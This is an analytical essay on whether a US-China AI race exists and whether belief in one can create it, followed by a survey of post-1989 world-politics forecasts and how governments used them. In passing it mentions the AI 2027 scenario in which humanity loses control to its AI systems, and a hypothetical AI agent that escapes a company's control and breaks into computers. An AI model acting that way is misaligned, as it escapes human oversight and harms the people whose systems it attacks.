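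The people in office explain the direction of policy better. The strongest American case is the 2022 chip controls, because officials with a worked-out view acted without a crisis and against the interests of the biggest seller, and the controls lasted. The 2025 appointments brought in people who thought that winning meant selling, and policy changed to match within months, but this case is less clear because the president, the party and the donors changed at the same time. In Britain, Hogarth began running the government's AI taskforce two months after writing an essay about slowing down AI development.

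Lobbying's influence is clearest in the details of policy. After the technology leaders' calls in May 2026, the government's early access to dangerous models shrank from 90 days to 30, while most of the text stayed the same. Hall would call that a first-order change. Lobbyists have had much less success with larger requests. Efforts to override state AI laws have repeatedly failed, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, and Amodei has not won the mandatory tests he wants. That is partly because the industry no longer agrees on what to ask for, and a president who hears opposite advice from Huang and Amodei can choose which to follow.

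The events of 2026 come close to providing a test that a change of government can't, because the same president, with the same party and many of the same donors, changed position mid-term. He accepted voluntary tests that David Sacks reportedly lobbied against, which is some evidence that events, and perhaps polls, influenced him. But Brockman also signed the September accord, and he and his wife Anna had given $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025, so some of the president's backers wanted this outcome. Only a lasting decision that nearly the whole industry opposed would show that officials were following a story about AI rather than the companies that tell it. The June export controls on Anthropic might have become such a decision, but the Commerce Department dropped them after eighteen days.

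## Is there an AI race, and can belief in one create it?

When people say that the United States and China are in an AI race, they may mean three things. Companies in both countries compete for customers. Their armed forces compete to use AI in war. In the strongest version, both states are trying to build AGI first, because whoever succeeds will dominate the other. The commercial and military competition is real. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI first, although Aschenbrenner's argument and much of the Biden administration's later chip policy depended on that claim. The claim could still become true if American officials act on it and give China a reason to race.

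### What China is trying to do

In August 2025 the Chinese government set out its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its AI strategy. As Transformer points out, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government wants all industries to use AI, mainly to raise growth and cope with an ageing population, and it aims for more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less like something countries would race to reach.

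Published plans are weak evidence by themselves, since a government running a secret race would leave it out of them. Large movements of chips and money are harder to hide. A state-led AGI project would require the state to pool scarce computing power, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do that. It also lets companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of strong models, which would be odd if it thought these were early versions of a decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

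Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Transformer notes that Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Zhipu is small by Chinese standards. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers compete on other things, such as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

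It is harder to tell whether China is unwilling to race for AGI or just unable to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on more computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Someone who believes in the race could take this as proof that the chip controls are working. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, while China builds up its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably take every good chip it could get.

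### The evidence for a race

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though not everyone in China means the same thing by the term. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. But some of the companies are serious competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

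Part of that progress may come from copying. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The White House had made a similar accusation in the spring, according to Axios's *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an American official calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Distillation is good evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up but poor evidence of a plan to reach AGI first, because a company can follow the leader cheaply by copying its outputs but would struggle to overtake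 it that way.

China's proposed export controls are better evidence that the state is involved. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, and that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. So Beijing now thinks some AI is worth guarding, but it does not yet treat its best models as secrets. The draft came four years after Washington began restricting chips, so it may partly be a reaction.

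There is clearer evidence of military competition over AI. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and American forces have used AI heavily in Iran. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the American commander there as saying that AI cut the time needed to identify targets from "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". McGuire concludes that the force with the better AI model will have a decisive advantage in future wars. The Iran example offers limited support for that conclusion, because Iran is a much weaker opponent than China. Faster targeting also doesn't require AGI, so two armies can compete over it for decades without either state trying to build a superintelligence.

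The word "race" doesn't fit commercial and military competition in AI well. Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, while AI keeps improving with no obvious end. A company or an army that falls behind one year can catch up the next. Only the contest for AGI is supposed to have a finish line, and people disagree about where it is.

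Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This seems roughly right about the Chinese government, though he gives too little weight to the stated aims of Chinese companies. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

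### How a belief can make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors rush to take out their money, and the rush makes the bank fail. Those who panicked will then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

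International relations has a similar idea, the security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950. A state arms itself to feel safe. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe even if neither is aggressive.

A small game shows how the two ideas combine. Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with the United States first.

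| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each do best if both hold back, because they avoid the cost and danger of racing. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. China faces the same payoffs, so each side wants to race only if it expects the other to.

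Let *p* be the probability American officials assign to China racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third. If the officials put *p* at 20%, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. If a persuasive essay raises their estimate to 40%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race. China then sees the United States racing, and its best reply is to race too. Both get 2 instead of 4, and the essay's forecast comes true even if China did not intend to race when the essay was published.

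The result depends on the 3 in the table, the value of racing while the other side holds back. Aschenbrenner would probably value this above mutual restraint, at 5 for example. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, and both sides would race even if each trusted the other completely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. So people who disagree about whether the race narrative could create a race often have a more basic disagreement about how much a state would gain by winning alone.

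Rendall and colleagues think the winner would gain little, because it might lose control of its own superintelligence. Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months, so a government that drops its safety rules to get ahead gives up something permanent for a temporary lead. But Abiri's figures come from a period when people did most of the research, so they don't show whether leads will last once AI does it.

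The game also treats each country as one player. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete hard with each other even if China had no AI industry, so fear of China can't be the whole reason for America's spending. But Beijing can't easily tell whether American data centres are being built out of commercial rivalry or to defeat China.

Some evidence suggests that the cycle has begun. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. The company trained its model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. Each government used DeepSeek's success to support a policy that the other feared. American officials took it as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as evidence that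 a blockade had failed and that China should rely on itself.

Liu and Widder show that claims about a race help justify spending and restrictions, which people later cite as proof of the race. Transformer reports a smaller example from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. But Liu and Widder go too far when they deny that the race is a fact at all, because the chips, budgets and controls in their account are real.

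### The missile gap

American officials have built policy on a false estimate of a rival before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

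The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had photographs from the first spy satellites, and they cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, while the United States had several dozen missiles.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap. Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress in March 1961 to double the production capacity for Minuteman missiles, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 of them. The Soviet Union, whose weakness was now public, also built missiles quickly, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one. But the arms race that Kennedy had warned about intensified after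 his government learned that the gap did not exist.

The 1958 estimate went wrong because it described what the Soviet Union could build, and policymakers treated it as a description of what the country was building. Aschenbrenner's case that China will race has the same weakness. But dismissing every alarming estimate would also be a mistake, because officials sometimes underestimate a rival. In the late 1940s, American analysts thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

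Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap because analysts could count the launchers in them. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count and that current methods of measuring its abilities are often wrong. Inspectors might count chips, as Plan A proposes, but a photograph of a data centre can't show how good the algorithms inside it are. A false AI gap could therefore last much longer than the missile gap did.

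### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting for December. After the Washington summit, both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

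The two governments described the subject in different words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and an "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

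In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific in an interview the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is considerably broader than the similar commitment Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

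Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, and said America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned against regulation.

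In the game, the talks would help if they lowered each side's estimate of the chance that the other will race. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions probably does little, because it is very easy to make and neither side can check that the other is keeping it. The incident channel may be more useful. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent that then broke into American computers, someone in Beijing could use the channel to explain what had happened before Washington concluded that it was under attack.

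The talks are also weak evidence about whether there is a race. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, then built thousands more warheads. A step that required a government to give something up would be better evidence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share methods for making AI safe, as the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains from a rival losing control of a superintelligence, so the United States could share them even without an agreement.

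### Warnings that aim to be wrong

A forecast can also prevent what it describes. Merton called this a suicidal prophecy. In a 1936 essay, he gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism. Socialists who believed the prediction helped organise trade unions, which made it less likely to come true.

*AI 2027* is a forecast of this kind. In the ending where the race continues, humanity loses control to its own AI systems. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures, so they would be delighted if the forecast proved wrong because people listened. But writers can't control how readers respond to a warning. In the scenario, China also steals an American model and stays a few months behind, and a reader who worries more about China than about AI can finish it more determined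 to race. Vance's question about whether China would join a pause suggests he read it partly this way.

These effects make it hard to judge afterwards whether a narrative was right, even if everyone agrees on what happened. If the United States and China are openly racing for AGI in 2030, believers in the race will say they predicted it, and critics will say the believers caused it. If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, some people will credit the warning and others will call it a false alarm.

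Scientists have evaluated at least one forecast that governments prevented from coming true. In the 1970s chemists warned that certain industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. The worst losses never happened, but researchers understood the chemistry well enough to calculate how bad they would have been without the treaty. Nobody has a comparable model of what China would have done if Americans had never talked about a race.

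The best substitute is to track how China's behaviour changes over time. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came before most of the American alarm, so it is fair evidence that China wanted to compete. The AI+ Initiative came almost three years after the first big chip controls and still left out AGI, which suggests that American policy hadn't yet pushed Beijing into a contest to build AGI. The draft export list of October 2026 is a small move in that direction. If the final list dropped the exemption for open-source models, that would be the clearest sign so far that the Chinese government had come to believe the American story.

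## What was forecast for world politics after 1989, and who acted on it?

When the Cold War ended, American foreign policy lost its organising idea. Since the late 1940s, presidents of both parties had followed containment, the policy of stopping Soviet power from spreading. Between 1989 and 1994, four American writers published rival accounts of what would drive world politics next. Each began as an article and found readers well outside universities.

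### Fukuyama: liberal democracy has no rival left

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist then at the think tank RAND, gave his forecast in a lecture in February 1989, nine months before the Berlin Wall fell. The magazine *The National Interest* published it that summer. In *Have We Reached the End of History?* (Fukuyama, 1989), he didn't claim that events would stop. By "history" he meant the contest between ideas about how to organise society, a usage he took from the German philosopher Hegel. His argument runs like this:

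1. In the long run, people's ideas shape politics and economics more than material conditions do.
2. Liberal democracy has had two serious rivals since 1900. Fascism lost its appeal when it led to ruin in 1945, and by 1989 even the Soviet elite no longer believed in communism.
3. No other set of ideas has both a programme for society and worldwide appeal.
4. So liberal democracy is the end point of the contest, even if many countries take a long time to get there.

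Fukuyama's best evidence for the first step is timing. Anyone who looked could see the faults of socialist economies by the 1950s, but their leaders waited decades to reform them, so he infers that they must have changed their minds. He concedes in a footnote that the Soviet leadership also feared falling behind in military technology, which is a material cause.

Francis Fukuyama considered two possible new rivals to liberalism, religion and nationalism. He thought political Islam had little appeal to non-Muslims, and that most nationalist movements wanted independence but had no wider plan for society. Once large states gave up ideologies that justified conquest, he expected them to care mainly about trade, and called this the "Common Marketization" of world politics.

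His critics often forget that he thought ethnic violence might even increase, and that he didn't expect Russia or China to become liberal societies in the foreseeable future. His central claim required only that such countries stop claiming to represent a higher form of society. This makes it very hard to refute, because a dictatorship with no ideology to export doesn't count against it. His forecast that large-scale war between large states was disappearing was much riskier.

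### Mearsheimer: Europe goes back to normal

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought the Cold War had kept Europe peaceful and predicted that people would miss it. About 50 million Europeans died in the two world wars, compared with probably no more than 15,000 in the two European conflicts between 1945 and 1990. In *Back to the Future* (1990), he credited the difference to the division of Europe between two powers, their rough military equality and their nuclear weapons.

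Mearsheimer is a realist, meaning he explains war by the distribution of power. No world government protects states from each other, so realists think each state must worry about what its neighbours could do. Mearsheimer thought more great powers would increase the danger. If the superpowers withdrew from Central Europe, he expected Europe to have about five great powers: Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. Two powers form only one pair that could go to war, while five form ten. With five, several could also combine against one, and it would be harder to judge who would side with whom.

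He thought the most likely result was that nuclear weapons would spread, probably in a crisis, when neighbours would be most tempted to attack before the new weapons were ready. He therefore recommended that the United States help Germany get nuclear weapons and try to stop any other country from getting them. He even hoped the Soviet Union would keep some troops in Eastern Europe.

Mearsheimer's forecast assumed that both superpowers would leave Central Europe and that NATO would stop working as an alliance. He wrote in a footnote that a partial withdrawal, with NATO surviving, was "also quite likely", and that he would not examine it. Readers who remember him as predicting war in Europe usually forget that his forecast depended on those two assumptions.

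### The democratic peace

Mearsheimer spent several pages attacking the democratic peace thesis, the theory that governments came to use most. In 1983 the political scientist Michael Doyle revived Immanuel Kant's idea that liberal states keep the peace with one another. In its modern form, the thesis is that democracies go to war about as often as other states but almost never fight each other. Its defenders usually explain this by arguing that voters bear the burden of war and so resist it, and that citizens of a democracy are reluctant to attack a government that other citizens have chosen.

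Mearsheimer objected that the first explanation implies democracies should fight fewer wars against everybody, and they don't. He also thought the lack of wars between democracies could be luck, since there were few democracies before 1945. If one country in ten is a democracy, only about one pair of countries in a hundred consists of two democracies, and most of those pairs are too far apart to fight. After 1945 there were many more democracies, but they also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which gave them a good reason to stay at peace with each other.

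Spreading democracy could also be dangerous, even if two stable democracies might be safe from each other. Walt (1998), in *International Relations*, noted research by Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder suggesting that countries may be more prone to war while they are becoming democracies.

Mearsheimer called this theory the central argument of Fukuyama's essay, which is slightly unfair. Fukuyama thought peace would come from the end of ideologies that justify expansion, so he expected even an undemocratic China to become less of a threat.

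### Huntington: conflict follows culture

Samuel Huntington, a Harvard professor and one of the best-known political scientists in America, thought culture would replace ideology as the main source of conflict. In *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993), he divided the world into seven or eight civilisations: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and possibly African. He expected the most important conflicts to break out along the borders between them.

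He gave six reasons. Religion and culture differ more deeply than political opinions do. More contact makes people more aware of these differences. Modern life weakens local loyalties, and religion fills the gap. Western power provokes other societies to return to their roots. Economic blocs work best among countries with a shared culture. Finally, people can change their politics more easily than their identity. He wrote that a communist can become a democrat, but Azeris cannot become Armenians.

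Huntington's strongest example was Bosnia, where Iran sent weapons to the Muslims, Russian volunteers fought alongside the Orthodox Serbs, and Germany pushed its partners to recognise Catholic Croatia. The 1991 Gulf War fits his argument less well. It began when one Arab state invaded another, and several Arab governments joined the Western side. He answered that much of the Arab public supported Iraq. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than one about what states do.

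Huntington was unusually willing to say which conflicts his theory made unlikely. Many people feared a war between Russia and Ukraine over Crimea, the Black Sea fleet and nuclear weapons. Huntington wrote that if civilisation is what counts, the likelihood of violence between the two "should be low", because both are Slavic and mostly Orthodox.

He advised the West to stay united, to take in the countries of Eastern Europe and Latin America closest to it in culture, and to learn to coexist with the rest. Foreign Affairs, which published the article, later noted that many readers missed his point that such clashes were a risk, not a certainty.

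### Kaplan: scarcity and collapse

Robert Kaplan, a travel writer and reporter, wrote about places the professors mostly ignored. Kaplan (1994), in *The Coming Anarchy*, used West Africa as a preview of what disease, crime, overpopulation and scarcity would do to much of the world. Twenty years later, in *Global Affairs with Robert D. Kaplan* (2014), he restated his argument that shortages of water and other resources, large numbers of young people and growing shanty towns inflame ethnic and religious divisions. In his account, governments then break down, and war turns into irregular fighting that is hard to tell from terrorism.

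Kaplan's evidence came from visiting slums in West Africa and Turkey. Such visits can show what collapse looks like but not how far it will spread, and he had gone to some of the places under the greatest strain. In 1994 he wrote about the forces behind "the next 50 years", but in Carnegie Council's *Robert Kaplan on the Underlying Forces that Drive our "Post-Modern" World* (2016), he said that nobody can predict the future and that he had only tried to make people less surprised by the next five or ten years.

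The table lists predictions from each account that events could contradict.

| Account | Main cause | Checkable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama | Ideas about how to organise society | No new ideology with worldwide appeal; growing pressure for political change in China; no large wars between large states |
| Mearsheimer | Number and strength of the great powers | If the superpowers leave Europe: more crises and wars than in 1945–90, new nuclear powers, weaker cooperation in the European Community |
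| Democratic peace | Type of government | Almost no wars between democracies, even as their number grows |
| Huntington | Culture, above all religion | More frequent, longer and bloodier conflicts between civilisations than within them; Turkey stays out of the European Community |
| Kaplan | Scarcity, disease and population growth | Borders lose meaning in much of the developing world; the Kurdish conflict becomes more central to the Middle East than the Israeli-Palestinian one |

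### Two theories with little uptake

Fukuyama was the only one of the four in government when his article came out. By the summer of 1989 he had moved to the State Department as deputy director of policy planning, and that December he was there amid heavy publicity (Education Week, 1989). But he gave the lecture before he took the job, and President George H. W. Bush's administration was cautious about the Soviet Union for most of that year, so the article probably neither reflected official thinking nor changed it. Fukuyama also left governments very little to do, since the victory he described had already happened.

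Mearsheimer gave governments plenty of advice and correctly expected them to ignore most of it. In 1993 he argued that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, but in January 1994 the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed to remove them. American troops stayed in Europe, as he wanted, but that is poor evidence of his influence, because he noted in his own article that the Bush administration already meant to keep NATO going.

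### Enlargement

President Clinton's staff wanted a single word to replace "containment", and called the search the Kennan sweepstakes after George Kennan, the diplomat who devised that policy. On 21 September 1993 Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, announced the result in *From Containment to Enlargement*, saying that the successor to containment must be "enlargement of the world's free community of market democracies" (Lake, 1993).

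Lake dismissed two of the grand forecasts, saying that the world had reached "neither the end of history nor a clash of civilizations". He relied instead on the democratic peace, arguing that new democracies make America safer because "democracies tend not to wage war on each other or sponsor terrorism". He asked his audience to picture a map on which the blue areas of market democracy grew, in place of the one schoolchildren had once seen, with a red blob to contain.

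Lake's speech gives some reason to doubt that the theory changed what the government did. He listed the administration's achievements, including aid to reformers in Russia and progress on the North American trade agreement, and then presented enlargement as the purpose behind them. But Bush had signed that trade agreement before Clinton took office. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the administration would pursue enlargement cautiously, and only where it matched American economic and military interests. If so, the doctrine can't explain much of what the administration did, because it applied only where other interests already favored the same policy.

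China was a better test, because there the doctrine conflicted with American business interests. In May 1993 Clinton made China's normal trading terms depend on progress in human rights. A year later he dropped the condition to protect those interests, although China had not met it. He did send troops to Haiti in 1994 to restore an elected president, but he also badly wanted to stop Haitian refugees from sailing to Florida.

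First Things' *A Foreign Policy of Avoidance* traces Lake's language to Woodrow Wilson, who wanted to make the world safe for democracy in 1917. Clinton's officials probably believed in the democratic peace partly because political scientists had found evidence for what American presidents already liked to say. Lake seemed unsure that a single doctrine was worth having. In *Defining Missions, Setting Deadlines*, Lake (1996) recalled that policymakers could once justify every act with the word "containment", and he warned that even the best policy can become a straitjacket.

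### NATO

The expansion of NATO is the clearest case for influence. According to the Moscow Times' *The US Role in the New World Order*, "enlargement" never caught on as a buzzword but became the basis for the Partnership for Peace, the military cooperation programme that NATO offered to former communist countries in January 1994. That month Clinton told Congress that "democracies don't attack each other", and said in Prague that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members but when. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999.

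Realists and liberals gave opposite advice on NATO expansion, which makes the case more informative than most. Realists, as Walt explains, expected expansion to provoke Russia when it was weak, while liberals expected it to steady new democracies. The Pentagon was sceptical at first, so Clinton wasn't just approving what his officials already wanted.

But he had other reasons. Lech Wałęsa of Poland and Václav Havel of the Czech Republic had pressed him in person in April 1993, five months before Lake's speech. Many voters in the Midwest had Polish, Czech or Hungarian families, and the Republicans promised NATO expansion in their 1994 campaign. Huntington's theory also supported admitting Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary, since all three lie on the Western Christian side of his line.

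Slovakia helps separate these explanations. It had been part of Czechoslovakia until 1993, shared its neighbours' culture and lay between the three countries in the first group to join. NATO left it out of that group mainly because its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, was governing undemocratically. Neither a map of civilisations nor a wish to push NATO eastwards explains that choice. Slovakia joined in 2004, after Mečiar had lost power, together with Romania and Bulgaria, two mostly Orthodox countries east of Huntington's line. So the belief that democracy brings security seems to have affected who joined and when. It is much harder to show that NATO would have stayed the same size without that belief.

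### Kaplan in Washington

Timothy Wirth, who ran global issues at the State Department, reportedly had Kaplan's article faxed to every American embassy. Clinton praised it in a speech on population that June. In *The Anarchy That Came*, published in The National Interest, Kaplan recalls that the environmentalist Lester Brown called the original article "the most xeroxed article of the decade".

Wirth already worked on population and the environment, and the article presented these subjects as matters of national security. He therefore had good reason to circulate it whether or not he had learned anything from it. Faxing it to embassies also took little effort, and nobody has shown that ambassadors acted differently after reading it.

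Washington's decision to stay out of African wars came from the battle of Mogadishu rather than from Kaplan's article. Eighteen American soldiers died in the battle in October 1993, and within days Clinton announced the withdrawal from Somalia. When the article appeared four months later, his officials were already drafting the stricter rules on peacekeeping that he signed in May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda. Kaplan may still have made it easier to see such wars as hopeless.

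Kaplan's article more plausibly influenced a research project. In 1994, at Vice President Gore's request, the CIA began paying a group of academics, the State Failure Task Force, to find out statistically which countries were likely to collapse. The project closely followed Kaplan's question, but the conflicts in Somalia, Yugoslavia and Rwanda would have been reason enough to ask it.

A stronger story concerns Kaplan's earlier book on the Balkans, which describes the region's old hatreds. In May 1993 Clinton was considering air strikes in Bosnia and arms for its government. He reportedly read the book, concluded that outsiders could do little, and lost interest in the plan. If this is true, the book changed Clinton's mind in the middle of a decision, even though Kaplan himself supported intervention. However, the British and French governments, which had troops in Bosnia, were also refusing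 to go along with the plan, and their refusal would have been enough to stop it.

### Huntington after September 2001

After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, Huntington's book on the clash of civilisations became a bestseller, and some of his critics conceded. Betts (2010), in *Conflict or Cooperation?*, quotes the Middle East scholar Fouad Ajami, who wrote "My mistake" about his earlier doubts over Huntington's prediction of a struggle between Islam and the West.

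President George W. Bush publicly rejected Huntington's thesis. Six days after the September 11 attacks, he visited a mosque in Washington and said that Islam was peace. In June 2002 he told graduating officers at West Point that, when it came to people's common rights and needs, "there is no clash of civilizations". He had practical reasons to say so. He needed Pakistan's help to fight in Afghanistan. Osama bin Laden had also agreed with the thesis when asked about it in an October 2001 interview, so accepting it would have confirmed his account of the war.

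Public speeches can hide what a government thinks, so the actions of Bush's officials matter too. In 2002 they began to register and fingerprint male visitors from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities. Critics thought the list followed Huntington's map of civilisations. But al-Qaeda recruited mostly in such countries, and a government that had never heard of Huntington might have drawn up the same list. In larger decisions, Bush did the opposite of what Huntington advised. Betts stresses that Huntington's first rule for keeping the peace was for the West to stay out of conflicts inside other civilisations, but Bush invaded Iraq.

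Other governments did act on Huntington's thesis, but to prove it wrong. Mohammad Khatami, Iran's president, proposed a "dialogue among civilizations", and the United Nations dedicated 2001 to it. Spain and Turkey followed in 2005 with an Alliance of Civilizations, which still has a UN office. These institutions are small, but they would be unlikely to have those names without Huntington.

### Iraq

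In November 2004 Bush said he cared so much about democracy in the Middle East because "democracies don't go to war with each other." By then the war in Iraq was 20 months old, and inspectors had concluded that Saddam Hussein had no stockpiles of the banned weapons that Bush had given as the main reason for invading.

The timing suggests that the Bush administration used the democratic peace to justify a decision it had already made. Bush had talked about democracy before the invasion too, most fully in a speech in February 2003, when most of the troops were already on their way. Congress's resolution of October 2002 mentions a democratic Iraq but deals mainly with weapons and terrorism. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary and the official most committed to a democratic Iraq, said in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons as the reason for war because everyone could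 agree on it.

That remark doesn't rule out that some officials wanted the war for democracy's sake and chose a more persuasive argument in public. The best evidence against this is the confidential minutes of a July 2002 meeting, leaked in 2005, at which the head of British intelligence reported to Tony Blair on talks in Washington. According to the minutes, Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and to justify it by terrorism and weapons, and there was "little discussion in Washington of the aftermath". If the US government had been going to war to build a democracy, it would presumably have discussed how to do so.

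A defender of the theory's influence could reply that officials planned so little because they believed the theory and assumed that Iraqis would turn to democracy once the dictator had gone. Fukuyama, who had signed a 1998 letter calling for Saddam's removal, later criticised his former allies for roughly this assumption. That belief probably helps explain why, after the invasion, the Americans insisted on elections and a new constitution instead of simply installing a friendlier general.

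None of the theorists had recommended such a war in the works that made them famous, and Huntington and Mearsheimer both opposed it. In Carnegie Council's *The World Ahead* (2011), Betts argues that two simpler creeds influenced American policy more than Fukuyama, Huntington or Mearsheimer did. One was a faith that trade would bring peace, and the other was the neoconservative belief in using American power to spread democracy. The theory of democratic peace was useful to both because officials could state it in one sentence, leaving out that it applies to pairs of established democracies and does not show that an army can create a democracy.

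## How well did the post-1989 forecasts hold up?

Every account got something right, but the verdict on half of the predictions depends on when they are checked. The table grades twelve predictions at three dates. "Yes" means that events up to that date fitted the prediction, "no" that they contradicted it, and "partly" that some fitted and some contradicted it. The grades are judgements, and some were close calls.

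| Account | Prediction | 2000 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama | No new ideology with worldwide appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukuyama | Growing pressure for political change in China | Partly | Partly | No |
| Fukuyama | No large wars between large states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mearsheimer | More wars and crises in Europe than in 1945–90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mearsheimer | New nuclear powers and weaker cooperation in Europe | No | No | No |
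| Mearsheimer | Serious rivalry between Russia and Ukraine | No | Partly | Yes |
| Democratic peace | Almost no wars between democracies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huntington | The bloodiest conflicts fall between civilisations | No | Partly | No |
| Huntington | Violence between Russians and Ukrainians is unlikely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huntington | Turkey stays out of the European Community, now the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
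| Kaplan | Borders lose meaning in much of the developing world | Partly | No | Partly |
| Kaplan | The Kurdish conflict becomes more central than the Israeli-Palestinian one | No | No | No |

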